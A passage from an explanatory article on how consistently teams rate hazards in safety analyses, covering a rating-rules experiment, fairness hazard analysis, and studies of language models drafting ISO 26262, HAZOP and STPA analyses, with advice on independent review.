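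Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the rules showed signs of making ratings more reliable. The evidence is weak, because the groups fully agreed on only one event in one round, and even that agreement was partly a coincidence. Two groups apparently rated the severity of unintended braking as S1, and the third rated it as S2. Under the standard's arithmetic, they could all reach level A only if they also disagreed about exposure or controllability.

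The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose the highest class, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than the other two. The groups also made different assumptions about details that the rules left open, such as whether an impact came from the front or the side. One group reported that people from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently.

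With so few participants and no group that continued without rules, the experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of practice. People also moved between groups, so the later ratings were not independent.

Rules can also make everyone agree on a wrong answer. The severity table gives S0, no injuries, when a vehicle travelling below 11 km/h hits a pedestrian standing still. The factory vehicle moves at 1.5 m/s, or 5.4 km/h, so every team that used this table would dismiss the hazard, even though the loaded vehicle could crush a worker against a rack. The full rules included the vehicle's mass, but the shortened version for the workshop did not. Khastgir and colleagues say they did not set out to test whether the rules were valid.

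### Learned components

Controlled comparisons in which independent teams analyse the same learned component are hard to find. Rismani and colleagues describe empirical work on system-level hazard analysis for AI as surprisingly minimal. Their case studies relied heavily on one lead author, so they don't show whether a second analyst would have found the same hazards.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) is closer to the subject of bias, as it examines how recruitment procedures, some of which use AI, could treat applicants unfairly. It reports that a team's make-up affected which hazards it could find, and that knowledge of bias, of study design and of recruitment all contributed. Marking hazards by hand on a printed diagram also helped the analysts notice parts of the process they had neglected. The study does not establish how many analysts are enough, or whether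 each additional one finds fewer new hazards.

### Language models as analysts

More recent evidence covers language models, which some safety teams now use to draft hazard analyses. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine of them on car hazards from industrial projects. Each model received a driving situation, described what could happen and rated it under ISO 26262. All the cases involved the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, so the test did not cover biased data or unsuitable models.

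A rating counted as correct in this test if it matched the engineers' rating. After training on borderline examples, two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations. A senior engineer settled the rest. Agreement was much higher than in the pod experiment, but the engineers were reviewing analyses that colleagues had already completed, which is easier to agree on than a rating from scratch.

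The best model scored 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A simple program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

The most dangerous error is to rate a hazard QM when it needs safety measures. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models made this error in 14.9 percent of the cases that engineers had rated A, B or C. When the prompt also asked them to write out their reasoning, the figure rose to 41.0 percent. Yet the highest share of correct levels, 53 percent, came from a model that was asked to write out its reasoning. QM is common in the data, so a model can probably get more answers right by rating too many hazards QM. A company that chose its tool by the share of correct answers might therefore get one that underrates too many hazards.

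Models also erred by rating hazards too high. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers rated the situation easy to control and gave it level B, while the model rated it uncontrollable and gave it level D.

Wu and colleagues are more positive about the models' written descriptions, but the results hardly support their claim that the models generally described hazardous events well. Another language model scored the descriptions against the engineers' versions. The models nearly always identified who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for describing the chain of events correctly. In one example, the model left out a downhill slope and the distance to the car ahead, and added that the road was straight. The scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope either, so the engineers may have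 known or assumed something that the model wasn't told.

Other studies used different definitions of a good answer:

- *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) counted how many generated scenarios made sense, and found that only 19 to 37 percent did. An engineer would therefore have to read roughly three to five scenarios to find a valid one. The suggested safeguards were mostly procedures for staff, the kind of control that depends on people following instructions.
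- Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and one other method. Both produced weak analyses, though ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive.
- Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites earlier work in which 64 percent of responses contained something useful, and another study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

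These figures are not comparable, because a response can contain something useful and still need correction. They also mainly measure the quality of what the models wrote. A model could produce only valid scenarios and still miss the one that injures somebody, just as the hospital teams missed omitted doses.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Teams may reach different verdicts because they found different hazards, rated the same hazard differently, or made different assumptions about the system's surroundings. A remedy for one of these differences may not reduce the others.

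| Disagreement | Example at the factory | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Different hazards | Only one team thinks of a person on a ladder | Diverse teams, independent analyses, incident records |
| Different ratings | One team rates exposure in the dim aisle E2, the other E4 | Rating rules with worked examples |
| Different assumptions | One team assumes that visitors always wear vests | Written assumptions, then measurement |

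Rating rules cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has listed. Where the rules leave gaps, analysts fill them with their own assumptions, so their ratings can still differ. For the dim aisle, a rule that set exposure by the number of crossings per shift would remove most of the disagreement if both teams used the same count.

When analysts write down their assumptions, they often find that they disagree about the conditions of use rather than the hazard itself. Siddique gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of somebody with dementia, and both ratings are correct. Similarly, the team that assumes people wear vests and the team that doesn't may agree entirely about the network. Counting vests at the factory gate for a day would settle their disagreement.

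A diverse team is more likely to find hazards that specialists overlook. A maintenance worker, for example, would probably mention ladders early on. The pod experiment suggests that diversity can also make it harder to agree on ratings, so it helps to collect hazards from everyone before discussing how to rate them.

Independent review works best when the reviewers miss different things. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) illustrates this with a person who finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70 percent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss

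$$0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$$

of the hazards. But if the assistant misses 70 percent of the hazards that the person misses, because those are the difficult ones, the result is $0.2 \times 0.7 = 14\%$. The assistant still finds 70 percent overall, but it adds much less.

A reviewer who sees the first analysis too early may also stop looking for anything else. Siddique therefore recommends that people finish their own analysis before they see the AI's output. This reasoning is plausible and applies equally to a second human team. However, Siddique's figure of 60 to 70 percent for the share of effort that engineers spend checking AI output, instead of searching for themselves, is an estimate. Khastgir and colleagues consider two full teams impractical in the car industry because of the time and staff they need. A less demanding version would be for a second team to independently analyse only the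 hazards that the first wants to set aside, plus one part of the process from the beginning.

Combining the lists also takes care. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses several language models for STPA and was also applied to itself. One hazard in that self-analysis was that software comparing only the wording of findings could count the same finding twice or drop it, and so misreport how far the models agree. People merging two handwritten lists can make the same mistake.

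### Can a subjective rating justify setting a hazard aside?

The pod experiment gives sceptics a good argument. If one group of experts rates a collision QM and two others rate it level C, whether the company investigates it depends on which group it hired. Companies also have a reason to prefer the lower rating. Khastgir and colleagues write that car makers always push for lower levels to save development costs, and that this sometimes makes the ratings inconsistent.

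The usual reply is that engineers have to set priorities somehow, and that others can at least check a judgement if its reasons are written down. If the group that chose QM had written "pedestrians will step aside", another engineer could have asked how a pedestrian wearing headphones would hear the pod.

This reply is convincing for ratings, as long as somebody does the checking and has the authority to reopen the case. A low rating should therefore require more agreement than a high one. The factory could set a hazard aside only if two teams independently rated it low and gave compatible reasons. In the two rounds without rules, no two groups gave QM to the same event, so both events would have stayed in the analysis. This rule would add work on hazards that turn out to be harmless.

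The reply does not work for hazards that are missing from the list. Neither hospital team had recorded a judgement about omitted doses, so a reviewer checking every entry would have found nothing to correct. Only the incident reports revealed the gap, and a factory with a new vehicle has none yet. It would have to use records from similar vehicles or watch closely for near misses during a supervised trial.
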